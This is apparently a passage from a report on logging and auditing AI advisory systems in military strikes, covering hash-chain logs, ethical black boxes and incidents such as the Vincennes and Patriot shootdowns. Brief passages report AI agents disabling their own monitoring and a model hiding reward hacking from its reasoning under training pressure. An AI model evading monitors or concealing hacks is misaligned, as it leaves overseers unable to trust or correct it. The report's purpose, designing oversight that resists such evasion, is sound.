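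A flag is worth checking even though it is usually false, because a flagged strike has about a 15.5 per cent chance of being mistaken, compared with 2 per cent for strikes overall. If each check took 40 seconds, like the second camera pass in the convoy example, checking all 116 flags would take about 77 minutes. That is little time across 1,000 strikes, but a 40-second check is too slow for a target that will be among houses in half a minute.

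The two mistaken strikes that the system did not flag will go ahead under any of these policies unless someone catches them independently. Suppose that staff caught 10 of the 20 mistaken strikes on their own before the system was introduced. If they then relied on the system to find mistakes and heeded half of its 18 correct flags, they would catch 9, one fewer than before. Kahn and colleagues could not study this kind of error because their design did not let participants correct an answer when the adviser was silent.

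An auditor who examined only dismissed warnings would get a distorted picture. If commanders heeded half the flags, the auditor would open 58 files and find that the commander had been right to go ahead in 49 and mistaken in 9. The auditor would miss the 2 mistaken strikes that the system never flagged and the 49 sound strikes that commanders gave up because of false alarms. The unflagged mistakes are hard to find in any case, because a random sample of 100 of the 884 unflagged strikes would have only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them.

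Counting dismissals would be worse still. The discerning commanders dismissed 81 warnings and those who tossed a coin dismissed 58, so the better commanders would look more reckless. Commanders who obeyed every warning would have a perfect record, although they would have cancelled 98 sound strikes. If promotions depended on that count, the army would in effect turn its advisory system into a veto without changing the software. A fairer audit would measure how often each commander heeded correct warnings and how often incorrect ones. Auditors would need to find out what was really at each target, including those that were never struck.

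### Warning fatigue

People stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong, as pilots did with early ground-collision alarms. In the 1,000-strike example, there are more than five false alarms for every correct warning. If the warnings came in random order, a commander would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing ten false alarms before the first correct warning, and experience would then seem to justify dismissing the eleventh.

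The aircraft, robot and gunner experiments are too short to measure the effects of fatigue, since each participant made only 10 or 12 decisions. Fatigue could lead commanders to dismiss correct warnings much more often in the third month of a deployment than in a session lasting a few minutes. Most of the experiments also gave no feedback after the practice rounds, so participants had little chance to learn that an adviser was unreliable.

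To reduce false alarms, designers could make the system less sensitive, so that it flagged only 70 per cent of the mistaken strikes and 2 per cent of the sound ones. Commanders would see about 34 flags instead of 116, and 14 of them, or about 41 per cent, would be correct. If commanders trusted the flags enough to heed 12 of those 14, they would stop 12 mistaken strikes, compared with 9 under the more sensitive system. A system with a veto would block the strikes it flagged whether or not commanders trusted it, so its designers would have less reason to accept the extra misses.

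Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Commanders will read the warnings of a system that is nearly always right, but they may also take its silence to mean that there is nothing to check.

### Careful or merely compliant

A log might make commanders check warnings more carefully and get better at telling right ones from wrong ones. It might instead make them heed more warnings of both kinds, because obedience is easier to defend afterwards. In the 1,000-strike example, suppose commanders heeded half of the right warnings and half of the wrong ones before they knew the system was recording them. If they become more obedient and heed two-thirds of both, they stop 12 mistaken strikes and about 65 sound ones. If they become more careful and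 heed two-thirds of the right warnings but only one-third of the wrong ones, they stop the same 12 mistaken strikes and about 33 sound ones.

The experiments described above cannot distinguish these effects. The researchers recorded everyone's answers, so they had no unrecorded group for comparison, and their records did not threaten anyone's career as a military log might. Being observed may have made some participants more cautious than they would be in private. It is equally possible that they would have taken more care if a court might one day read their answers.

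Commanders may plausibly comply with machine advice partly to protect themselves from guilt or blame, which Dobos and colleagues call "moral buffering". A log would strengthen that motive because it would record when a commander dismissed a correct warning, whereas heeding a false alarm usually has no visible result except that a strike does not happen. The main exception is when a patrol had asked for the strike and was left without help.

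The same motive applies to recommendations to strike, because a commander who rejects one and lets a real supply convoy escape has also gone against the machine on the record. Logging could therefore make commanders less likely to dismiss correct warnings but more likely to follow wrong recommendations. When the software both recommends a strike and warns against it within 31 seconds, as in the convoy example, the commander can cite the machine to defend either choice.

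Auditing a system may also affect how officers use it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. These officers, who were more senior than the cadets in the other American studies, said they would trust AI more if it was precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. The survey measured only attitudes, not behaviour, and the oversight applied to the AI rather than to the officers' own choices. But if officers trust a system more because outsiders inspect it, regular audits could lead them to check its advice less.

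## Whether an event log can be complete and trustworthy in combat

An event log is useful to an auditor only if it contains enough to reconstruct a decision and nobody has secretly altered it. Engineers have known for decades how to keep such a log on a computer in a guarded building, but in combat an explosion can destroy the recorder, jamming can cut it off from headquarters for hours, and the people whose decisions it records may have the easiest access to it.

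### What an outsider needs to know

Suppose an investigator who has never met the commander in the convoy example opens the log a year later. The table lists what the log would need to contain, with invented entries for the first warning and the order.

| What the log needs | Warning at 31 s | Order at 58 s |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Video frame, 0.4 seconds old; map of houses, 9 days old | Video frame, 0.4 seconds old; same map |
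| Model and software versions | Vehicle model 4.2, display software 1.9 | Same |
| Advice and stated confidence | Third vehicle may be an ambulance, 35 per cent; suggests a 40-second camera pass | Recommendation and warning both still open |
| What the screen showed | Large countdown, warning below it, roof picture the size of a postage stamp | Same layout, 32 seconds left |
| Human action and reason | None yet | Strike on all four vehicles; "reason" field empty |
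| Synchronised time | Terminal 14:07:31.2; recorder 14:07:31.0 | Terminal 14:07:58.2; recorder 14:07:58.0 |

The age of each input matters because the software may calculate correctly from old information. The countdown depended on where the houses stood, and displaced families could have set up camp beside the road in the nine days since the last map update.

The log needs a picture of the screen because an instruction to display a warning doesn't prove that the warning appeared. Another window might have covered it, or the display might have frozen. The picture also shows how prominent the warning was, though it can't show where the commander was looking. In these entries, the commander would have had to find a muddy cross in an image the size of a postage stamp, which counts in the commander's favour and against the designer.

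*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways that logs fall short of European rules for civilian AI. A log may leave out whole categories of event, lack required fields such as the operator's identity, or fail to link an output to the input that produced it. It may also depend on manual entries or samples. A recorder that kept one record in ten could easily have missed both the ambulance warning and the order. Some logs have no link to the system's version, and without the version numbers an investigator can't test the same software. The paper traces most logging gaps to decisions that designers make before anyone uses the system, so an army that discovers a gap after a strike can fix it only for later strikes.

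A "seen" button records the same thing whether a commander rejected a warning or only noticed it. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose a more informative record for AI that helps security teams at financial firms. Each finding has a confidence score, references to the evidence behind it, and a status: open, acknowledged, accepted, rejected or corrected. In the convoy example, the first warning would have become "acknowledged" at 38 seconds and stayed that way. An auditor could then count how often a commander went ahead without rejecting the warning. Fatouros and colleagues have not tried the design in daily use, and a bank's analysts usually have more than 90 seconds to respond.

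The log should also include advice that was never displayed. If a confidence gate of the kind Wei and Shu describe had discarded the 35 per cent warning, a log of the screen alone would suggest that the software had detected nothing. The convoy log has no entries between 38 and 58 seconds, and an investigator can't tell whether the commander was quiet or the recorder had stopped working. A numbered "still running" record every second, even when nothing happens, would show whether the recorder was still working.

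### The ethical black box

Robotics researchers have worked on a similar recorder for about a decade. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store what the robot sensed and its relevant internal states. Investigators could then find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and who was responsible.

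Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Each record has a date and time, and can include sensor readings, a camera frame, a sound clip, typed commands, and a code for the robot's decision with the reason for it. A separate record gives the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot.

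Several of the draft's features suit a military log. It has separate fields for the position the robot ordered a motor to take and the position the motor actually took. A military log should likewise separate the warning the software sent from the screen the commander saw. The draft also has two time fields, in case the robot's clock differs from the recorder's. The sound clip would have filled the most important gap in the convoy log, because a microphone could have picked up the commander's question to the intelligence officer about ambulances. But commanders might object to a microphone in a command post, and they could step outside to talk.

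Data flows only one way, from the robot to the black box, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. In an advisory system, this one-way flow should also stop the adviser from reading, changing or deleting what it has sent. The adviser should not control its own log because AI agents sometimes take routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitors them. OpenAI disclosed this in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A separate recorder with its own processor and storage would keep the log out of the adviser's control.

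Other features of the draft suit a military log less well. Apart from housekeeping fields such as the time, every field in the robot's operational records is optional, so a recorder could comply without storing a single decision. The draft has a field for the robot's reasons but no standard field for a human's. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. That works for a crash, when investigators mostly want the last few minutes, but the records of a strike could be gone if a villager reports it weeks later.

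The draft also protects each record with a checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. This kind of checksum reveals accidental damage from causes such as a faulty memory cell, but not deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A tamper-evident log needs a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, commonly 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

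A hash chain ties each record to all the records before it. If r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the resulting hash, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i)).

The software calculates each new hash from the previous hash and the new record together. The chain begins from a fixed value, h(0). The table shows what happens if someone later changes the confidence in the ambulance warning from 35 to 5 per cent. The hashes in the table are made up, and real ones would be 64 characters long.

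| Record | Contents | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendation to strike, 0 s | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Commander opens it, 12 s | 09c7 | 09c7 |
| 3 | Ambulance warning, 31 s | e2b8 | 5d30 |
| 4 | "Seen", 38 s | 77fa | c916 |
| 5 | Order to strike, 58 s | 31d4 | 8be2 |

If a forger changes the percentage but leaves the old hashes in place, the hashes no longer match the records. If the forger also recalculates every hash from record 3 onwards, the log on the device is consistent again. Auditors can then detect the forgery from the chain only if someone else kept an original hash, such as 31d4, or if each hash comes with a proof that the forger cannot produce.

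Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed such a proof for machines that an attacker might capture. It works in five steps:

1. Before the mission, the device and a trusted computer at headquarters agree on a secret starting key, A(0).
2. The device encrypts each new record with a key that it derives from the current secret key, A(i).
3. It adds the encrypted record to the hash chain.
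4. It calculates a tag from the new hash and A(i). Nobody can calculate the right tag without that key.
5. It calculates the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and permanently erases A(i).

The last step protects earlier records. Someone who seizes the device after record 500 finds only the key for record 501. Because the hash function cannot be reversed, the captor cannot recover the key for record 3 and make a valid tag for a changed warning. Headquarters kept A(0), so it can compute every key, check every tag and read every record.

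That arrangement assumes that headquarters is honest. The tags depend on a key that headquarters shares with the device, so headquarters could use it to forge the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey had banks and electronic wallets in mind. A bank has little reason to forge its customers' fraud records, but an army under investigation for a strike may have a strong reason to forge its log. Kelsey later mentioned a better option, Jason Holt's extension of the method to digital signatures, in an email quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006). The device signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If the device replaces and erases its private keys as it goes, an outside investigator can check the log and headquarters cannot forge it. Someone would still have to make sure that nobody copied the first private key.

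Schneier and Kelsey also suggest dividing the starting key among several machines, so that a minimum number of them are needed to recover it. An army could give one share each to the unit, its headquarters and an inspector general, and require any two shares to recover the key, so that a forger in one office would need an accomplice in another.

The chain also limits how much an army can hide when it releases only part of a log. Because the hashes cover the encrypted records, an investigator can check that the chain is unbroken without reading the records. Headquarters can hand over the decryption keys for certain types of record, such as warnings and orders, and withhold those that would reveal an intelligence source. An army accused of approving targets in 20 seconds could still refuse to decrypt thousands of approvals, but it could not release one favorable entry and conceal that the others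 existed.

### What someone with the device can still do

Suppose an officer wants to hide the ambulance warning after the strike. If the officer changed record 3, its tag would no longer match, and the key needed to compute a new tag no longer exists on the device. But the officer could delete everything after record 2. The remaining log would still be valid, and it would show the commander opening a recommendation to strike four vehicles, with no warning.

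Schneier and Kelsey's device writes a closing record when it shuts down normally. An officer who deletes every entry after record 2 cannot forge a closing record in their place, because the device has already erased the key for record 3. In an office, headquarters would notice the missing closing record and suspect tampering. In combat, a shell or a dead battery also leaves a log without one, so the officer could delete the newest entries, wipe the current key, smash the terminal and blame the enemy.

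Keeping copies of the latest hash elsewhere makes it much harder to delete the end of the log undetected. If headquarters holds the hash 31d4 and a note that it belongs to record 5, a log that stops at record 2 is missing at least three records. If the device sends one hash a minute, the officer could delete only what it recorded since the last hash without being detected. In the convoy example, a hash sent at 60 seconds would cover both warnings and the order, but not the operator's shot at 66 seconds.

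A designer could close the gap around the most important moment by attaching the latest hash to the order. The order has to reach the weapon operator anyway, so this needs no extra transmission, and the operator's station would then hold proof of everything the terminal had recorded up to that point. The operator could not read the warning about the ambulance from the hash. If the recorder failed, an advisory-only system would still have to pass the order on without a hash, because blocking it would override the commander. A commander could exploit this by switching off the recorder, but the operator's station would log that the order arrived without a hash.

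Pairs of machines can also regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs, which Schneier and Kelsey describe as a way to build a lattice across a whole network. To remove a warning without detection, the officer would have to corrupt every machine that had received a later hash. A battalion has dozens of radios, vehicles and terminals that could take part, and their crews would not all have a reason to help the officer.

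A hash held elsewhere proves that something is missing, but not what it was. If the terminal burns, nobody can recover the warning from the 32-byte hash at headquarters. Headquarters would need a copy of the record as evidence of the decision. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware that cannot erase data, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Someone could still destroy the printout by burning it.

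Someone who captures the device can also add false entries with valid tags from then on. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an intruder could stage a fake break-in hours after the real one, so that investigators would trust the false entries written in between. The captor could also alter the entry being written at the moment of capture if the device has not yet replaced its key.

The most important limitation, raised in Kelsey's email, is that these logs work only if the software records events faithfully. A supplier or an army could install software that never records warnings below 50 per cent confidence, and every hash and signature would still be valid, because they only reveal changes made after an entry is written. To find out whether the software records faithfully, an inspector would have to test it before deployment, for example by showing it a known ambulance and checking that the expected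 entries appear.

### How much data the log produces

Suppose an advisory system writes ten 2-kilobyte records a second during a 12-hour shift. The log would total 864 megabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card, so storage limits do not justify keeping a poor log.

Sending the log is harder. At 20 kilobytes a second, it needs a link that carries 160 kilobits a second. If the unit's only link is a slow radio that carries 9.6 kilobits a second and has no other traffic, the log would need about 17 times the radio's capacity, and sending one shift's records would take 200 hours.

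| What the device sends | Average rate | Total in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every record | 160 kilobits a second | 864 megabytes |
| One important record a minute | 267 bits a second | 1.44 megabytes |
| One 32-byte hash a minute | About 4 bits a second | 23 kilobytes |

Almost any working link can carry a hash each minute. But an army that wants evidence to survive may do best with the option in the middle row, which is to send warnings, responses and orders as well. These make up a tiny fraction of all the records, and each would take less than two seconds to send over the slow radio. Headquarters would then have the ambulance warning itself, and could use the hashes to check whether anyone had tampered with the rest.

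These records hold numbers and text but no video. A compressed video stream of 2 megabits a second would add 10.8 gigabytes per shift, which is easy to store but hard to transmit. The video could stay where it is, with a reference to it in the log, as Fatouros and colleagues do with sensitive evidence to keep copies from spreading. But a reference to a file on a drone is useless if the drone crashes, and somebody could replace the file. The log should include a hash of each image that prompted a warning, and the terminal should keep its own copy of the image. A hundred such images at 200 kilobytes each would take up only 20 megabytes.

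A recorder that overwrites its oldest entries, like the one in Winfield and colleagues' draft, would need enough memory to hold everything recorded between uploads. With 432 megabytes, it would hold only the last six hours of a 12-hour shift. Overwriting also removes the beginning of the hash chain, so to check the oldest surviving record, an investigator would need a copy of an earlier hash stored outside the recorder.

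### Degraded communications and lost hardware

Schneier and Kelsey call the frequency of sending records a "knob" that a designer can turn even while the system is running. A device likely to be captured within a minute should send its records once or twice a minute, while one unlikely to be captured for weeks can wait much longer. In combat, the risk of losing the device is often highest when the link is worst, because an enemy about to attack has a reason to jam the radios first. A unit may also keep radio silence so that the enemy can't locate it, and sending even 32 bytes would break that silence.

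Suppose jamming lasts three hours and the device accumulates 216 megabytes of unsent records. If the link returns at 320 kilobits a second, new records take up half of that capacity, and the backlog takes another three hours to clear. As soon as the jamming ends, the device can send a single hash that commits it to all the records from those three hours, and it can send the important records next. *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs* (Kelsey and Schneier, 1999) also describes how to reduce the amount of data that the two sides must exchange to check such a log over a slow link.

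Until the link returns, only the device has any record of those three hours. Key erasure still prevents anyone from changing the earlier records without detection, but an officer could delete the last three hours, destroy the device and say that a shell hit it. The best defence is a copy nearby. A cable or short-range radio to a second vehicle can work when the link to headquarters doesn't, and the second vehicle might survive a hit on the first. If each vehicle had an independent 20 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing both copies would be 4 per cent. Vehicles that travel together are often hit together, so the real benefit would be smaller.

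Without a data link, people can carry the evidence. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version in which couriers carry the messages that start a log, and another in which someone reads out about 22 digits over a voice line. A unit could read out its latest hash the same way at the end of each shift. Twenty digits are far fewer than a full hash needs, but according to Schneier and Kelsey, they give moderate protection against a forger who tries to match an existing number. They don't protect against one who prepares two versions of a log in advance and looks for a pair with the same number.

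Flight recorders have armoured cases that survive crashes, and investigators can usually reach the wreck. A military recorder may end up behind enemy lines, where a stronger case would only preserve its data for the enemy. The draft by Winfield and colleagues does not cover hardware. For a commander's terminal, money may be better spent on a second copy of the log than on armour.

### Clocks under jamming

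Many military devices set their clocks by satellite navigation signals. Jamming blocks those signals, so a device must rely on its own clock. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million will be off by about 0.9 seconds after 12 hours. An enemy can do more damage by broadcasting false signals that shift the clock by minutes.

A hash chain protects the sequence of events recorded on one device, even if the device's clock is wrong. If the first warning appears in the chain before the order to strike, nobody can claim that the warning came too late. The chain establishes only the sequence in which the device wrote the records, but that is usually close enough to the sequence of events.

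The times of events recorded on different devices are harder to compare. Suppose a jammer had left the clock at the weapon operator's station 40 seconds slow. The station would record the shot at 26 seconds instead of 66, and an investigator who trusted both clocks would conclude that the operator had fired 32 seconds before the commander gave the order. The operator could then be charged with firing without orders.

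Attaching a hash to the order would prevent this mistake too. The operator's log would contain a hash that could not have existed before the commander gave the order, and the record of the shot would come after that hash in the same chain. The investigator could establish the sequence without trusting either clock, but not the number of seconds between the events, which matters in a case with a 40-second camera pass and a 90-second countdown. Each device should therefore log when it last received a reliable time signal and how far its clock had drifted by then, so that the investigator can put a range on each time.

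In Schneier and Kelsey's method for exchanging hashes, a machine first checks that the other's clock is approximately right. If it isn't, the machine logs both times and the other's hash, then ends the exchange. Ending the exchange makes sense between electronic wallets, where a wrong clock may indicate fraud, but under jamming it would stop machines from protecting each other's logs when that protection is most needed. A military version should still log both times, to record the size of the disagreement, but continue the exchange.

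### Erasing data before capture

Soldiers who are about to lose sensitive equipment have good reason to erase or destroy it. The log might show the enemy where a drone was flying, what its cameras could recognise or which informant had described the road. An investigator wants the same data preserved. If the army gives every terminal an emergency erase button, a commander who has just hit an ambulance can erase the log and justify it by saying that enemy troops were close.

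Encryption removes much of this conflict. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the device erases each key after use, so a captor cannot read the earlier records even with complete control of the machine. The soldiers could leave the encrypted log behind, but they would still need to erase the current key, the AI model, the maps and any target lists, which an enemy could use at once. An emergency button could erase these without erasing the log.

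This protection is incomplete. Schneier and Kelsey's device stores the type of each record unencrypted, so that it can give different auditors access to different types. A captor could not read the ambulance warning, but might count the records of type "warning dismissed" and publish the number. Using neutral codes for the types would help. Encryption can also weaken with age. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey listed DES and SHA-1 among the suitable algorithms, and cryptographers have since broken both. An enemy who keeps a captured log for 20 years may become able to read it, which could still endanger an informant's family.

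An investigator also might not get the log if the crew leaves it behind, because the enemy would have it, without the keys, and headquarters would have only the keys. The enemy might hand the log over to embarrass the army, and the tags would then show whether it was genuine. But the army can count on having the evidence only if the device sent a copy before its crew abandoned it. A designer could have the emergency button transmit any unsent warnings and orders first, with a fixed limit of a few seconds. At 9.6 kilobits a second, five seconds is enough for three 2-kilobyte records, so the device would have to start with the most important ones.

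Some soldiers will destroy the whole terminal anyway, and nobody should expect them to wait for an upload with the enemy 200 metres away. An army could at least have the button send a short notice of the destruction, with the time, the place, the name of whoever pressed it and the latest hash. An auditor could then compare the notice with other evidence about where the enemy was. One erasure during a retreat would look normal, but three by the same unit, each within an hour of a disputed strike and far from any enemy, would justify an investigation.

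### Reasons that no log can capture

Even a complete, unaltered log would not show why the commander ordered the strike. The "reason" field could have helped, but it contains only what a person chose to type, possibly with a court in mind. Suppose the commander had typed "no time for second pass". The log would show that this was true at 58 seconds but not at 38, when the commander pressed "seen". It would not show whether lack of time was the real motive or an excuse for a decision made on other grounds.

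Requiring a commander to give a reason for going against a warning might be worse than making the reason optional. If the system held the order until the commander typed something, it would have a weak veto, and a commander in a hurry would probably type a single letter. An army could instead ask for the reason after the engagement. The log would show that the commander wrote it later, so an investigator could allow for hindsight.

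*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes an ethical black box that would record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This is plausible for a governor like Arkin's, because the log would contain the written rule that blocked the attack.

A large neural network has no such list of rules. It reaches its output through billions of calculations, and a log of them would mean little to an investigator. But many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An advisory system might write that the third vehicle has a pale shape on its roof, that the shape could be a cross, and that mud covers part of it. This text is easy to store, and an investigator will be tempted to read it as the cause of the warning.

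*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring an AI system's written reasoning as a valuable but imperfect way to catch intent to misbehave. It warns that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed and that developers' choices could make the reasoning less informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. The quoted passage concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the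 model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end, while the text appeared to improve. In a comparable run where training no longer used the reasoning, mentions of hacks were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

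One small run cannot show how often this happens, and nobody was training the model to recognise ambulances. Still, an army could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its lawyers sometimes found sentences such as "civilians are likely, but the commander prefers a strike" in the adviser's logged reasoning. If the supplier trained the model to stop writing them, the log would look better, but the model might still give the same weight to the commander's preference. An army that wants to learn from the reasoning should avoid penalising the model for what it writes there, and correct the advice by other means.

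Later models may also leave less reasoning to record. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. The test did not exist when Google released that model, so a buyer then could not have known how it would score. An army that replaces its model might therefore lose much of the value of its reasoning log even if it keeps the same recorder.

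Rerunning the same model is more reliable. If the army has kept the exact version, its settings and the original video frame, an investigator can remove the pale shape from the roof in the image and see whether the ambulance warning disappears. If it does, the shape mattered, whatever explanation the model wrote. The investigator can also vary the mud, the angle and the time of day, and repeat each test many times because the model's answers may vary. This takes expertise, and access that a supplier may be reluctant to give, and it is impossible if the army deleted the old version after an update. A hash of the model file in the log would let the investigator check that the version being tested is the one that advised the commander.

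## What investigators learned from the records of past strikes

After several attacks on the wrong target, investigators have had to work out what information a machine gave its users. Four cases between 1988 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare that information, what the system recorded, who obtained the record and what changed afterwards.

None of the systems involved was an advisory-only design with mandatory logging. The first two cases involved Aegis and Patriot, which control missiles and can fire them automatically. The third involved a crewed gunship and the fourth a set of target databases. The cases therefore cannot show how often commanders would heed an advisory system, or whether a log would make them more careful. They are also all failures, since nobody investigates a strike that a warning prevented. They are better evidence of what happens to a machine's record when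 the people who hold it have to explain a failure.

### The tapes from USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters the same day that the aircraft had been outside the civilian air route and descending towards the ship at high speed.

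Crowe was relying on the crew's reports, but the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar data and controls the missiles, had recorded its data on tape. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony, information from a nearby frigate and intelligence reports.

| | First account, from the crew's reports | What the inquiry established |
|---|---|---|
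| Altitude | Descending | Climbing steadily from take-off |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Route | Outside the civilian airway | Inside the assigned airway |
| Transponder | A military code linked to F-14 fighters | A civilian code |

The inquiry found a likely cause for the transponder error. An operator had left the equipment that reads transponder codes pointed at the area around the airport for about 90 seconds, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Nothing on the tapes matched the false reports of a descent. Fogarty attributed them mainly to stress and to what the report called "scenario fulfillment", in which crew members who believed that an F-14 was attacking unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief.

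A later explanation attributes more of the error to the software. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed the label to 4131. It later assigned 4474 to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about 4474 in the last minutes could have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner. This is plausible, but nobody has proved that the reused number caused the false reports.

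Aegis had the right altitude all along but did not show it on the large screens in front of the captain. An operator had to call up the altitude on a small readout and compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and depended on what other people called out. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if the system's own data had been the only source.

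The Vincennes shootdown is an unusual example in arguments about automation because the crew misread correct data from the ship's system. Laboratory studies of deference to machines mostly test whether people follow an output they have seen, but the captain of the Vincennes received the output through other people, who changed it. An advisory system that displayed "climbing, civilian code" directly to him might have prevented the shootdown, but its log would have needed to record what appeared on each screen.

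The Navy had the tapes because it owned them, and it published a censored version of the inquiry's report about seven weeks after the shootdown. The report contradicted the Pentagon's first account on every point in the table. Among these cases, it is the strongest example of a machine record correcting human testimony. The Navy was less frank in the published version about the ship's position. Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992, on television, that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired.

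Fogarty recommended no punishment for the captain. The inquiry led to recommendations for better displays, and the Navy began a research programme on decision-making under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

### Patriot and the missing signal

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and, depending on its settings, either recommends firing or fires by itself.

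On 23 March a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

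The British board of inquiry, which published its findings in May 2004, traced the false classification to the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, so they were broad enough to include a descending jet. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft that other units could see.

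The display was wrong, so reading it more carefully would not have helped this crew, although it would have helped the captain of the Vincennes. The crew's only independent check was a reply from the Tornado's transponder, and the board found no evidence that the transponder had answered any challenge during the flight. The board had to infer the reason. It thought a power failure was most likely, and believed that the cockpit might have given the airmen no warning of one. A recorder that stored the transponder's condition throughout the flight, and survived the crash, could have settled the question.

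The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. Patriot again mistook an aircraft for a missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a headquarters officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A log of that engagement might contain an order to prepare, followed by a launch, with no human order to fire between them. An investigator would also need the mode setting to tell whether a person or the system had decided to fire.

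The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a short summary in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

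The public accounts of both shootdowns contain conclusions but not the batteries' second-by-second data, so outsiders cannot compare what the crews remembered with what their screens displayed. Fogarty was able to make that comparison for the Vincennes.

An earlier Patriot failure shows that recorders can help reveal a fault before any investigation begins. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, examined why a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in February 1991. A small timing error in the software grew the longer the system ran. Israeli crews had recorded data from their own Patriots and reported the problem two weeks before the attack. American commanders in Saudi Arabia had decided not to connect portable recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.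 Corrected software reached the battery the day after the missile hit.

That fear is a reason to use the one-way connection described earlier for an ethical black box, which keeps the recorder from affecting the system it records. Without that assurance, a commander who expects an attack has a good reason to unplug the recorder.

### A hospital on the no-strike list

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, in the Afghan city of Kunduz. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) puts the death toll at at least 42. The crew had meant to support Afghan forces by attacking a different building, an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had taken.

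The military's inquiry found a series of failures. The gunship took off early for an emergency, before its crew had received a full briefing or loaded the no-strike list, which gives the locations of protected sites. In flight, the equipment for sending video and electronic messages failed. Believing that someone had fired a missile at them, the crew then moved farther away, which made their targeting sensors less accurate.

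When the gunship's crew entered the coordinates of the intelligence headquarters, the system directed them to an open field about 300 metres from it. They looked for a building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital. Once the gunship returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the hospital. They understandably trusted the description more after seeing the system get the location wrong.

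A minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram, an American air base. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The attack began at 2:08 a.m. An MSF call reached an American officer at Bagram at about 2:20, but the staff did not understand the mistake until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

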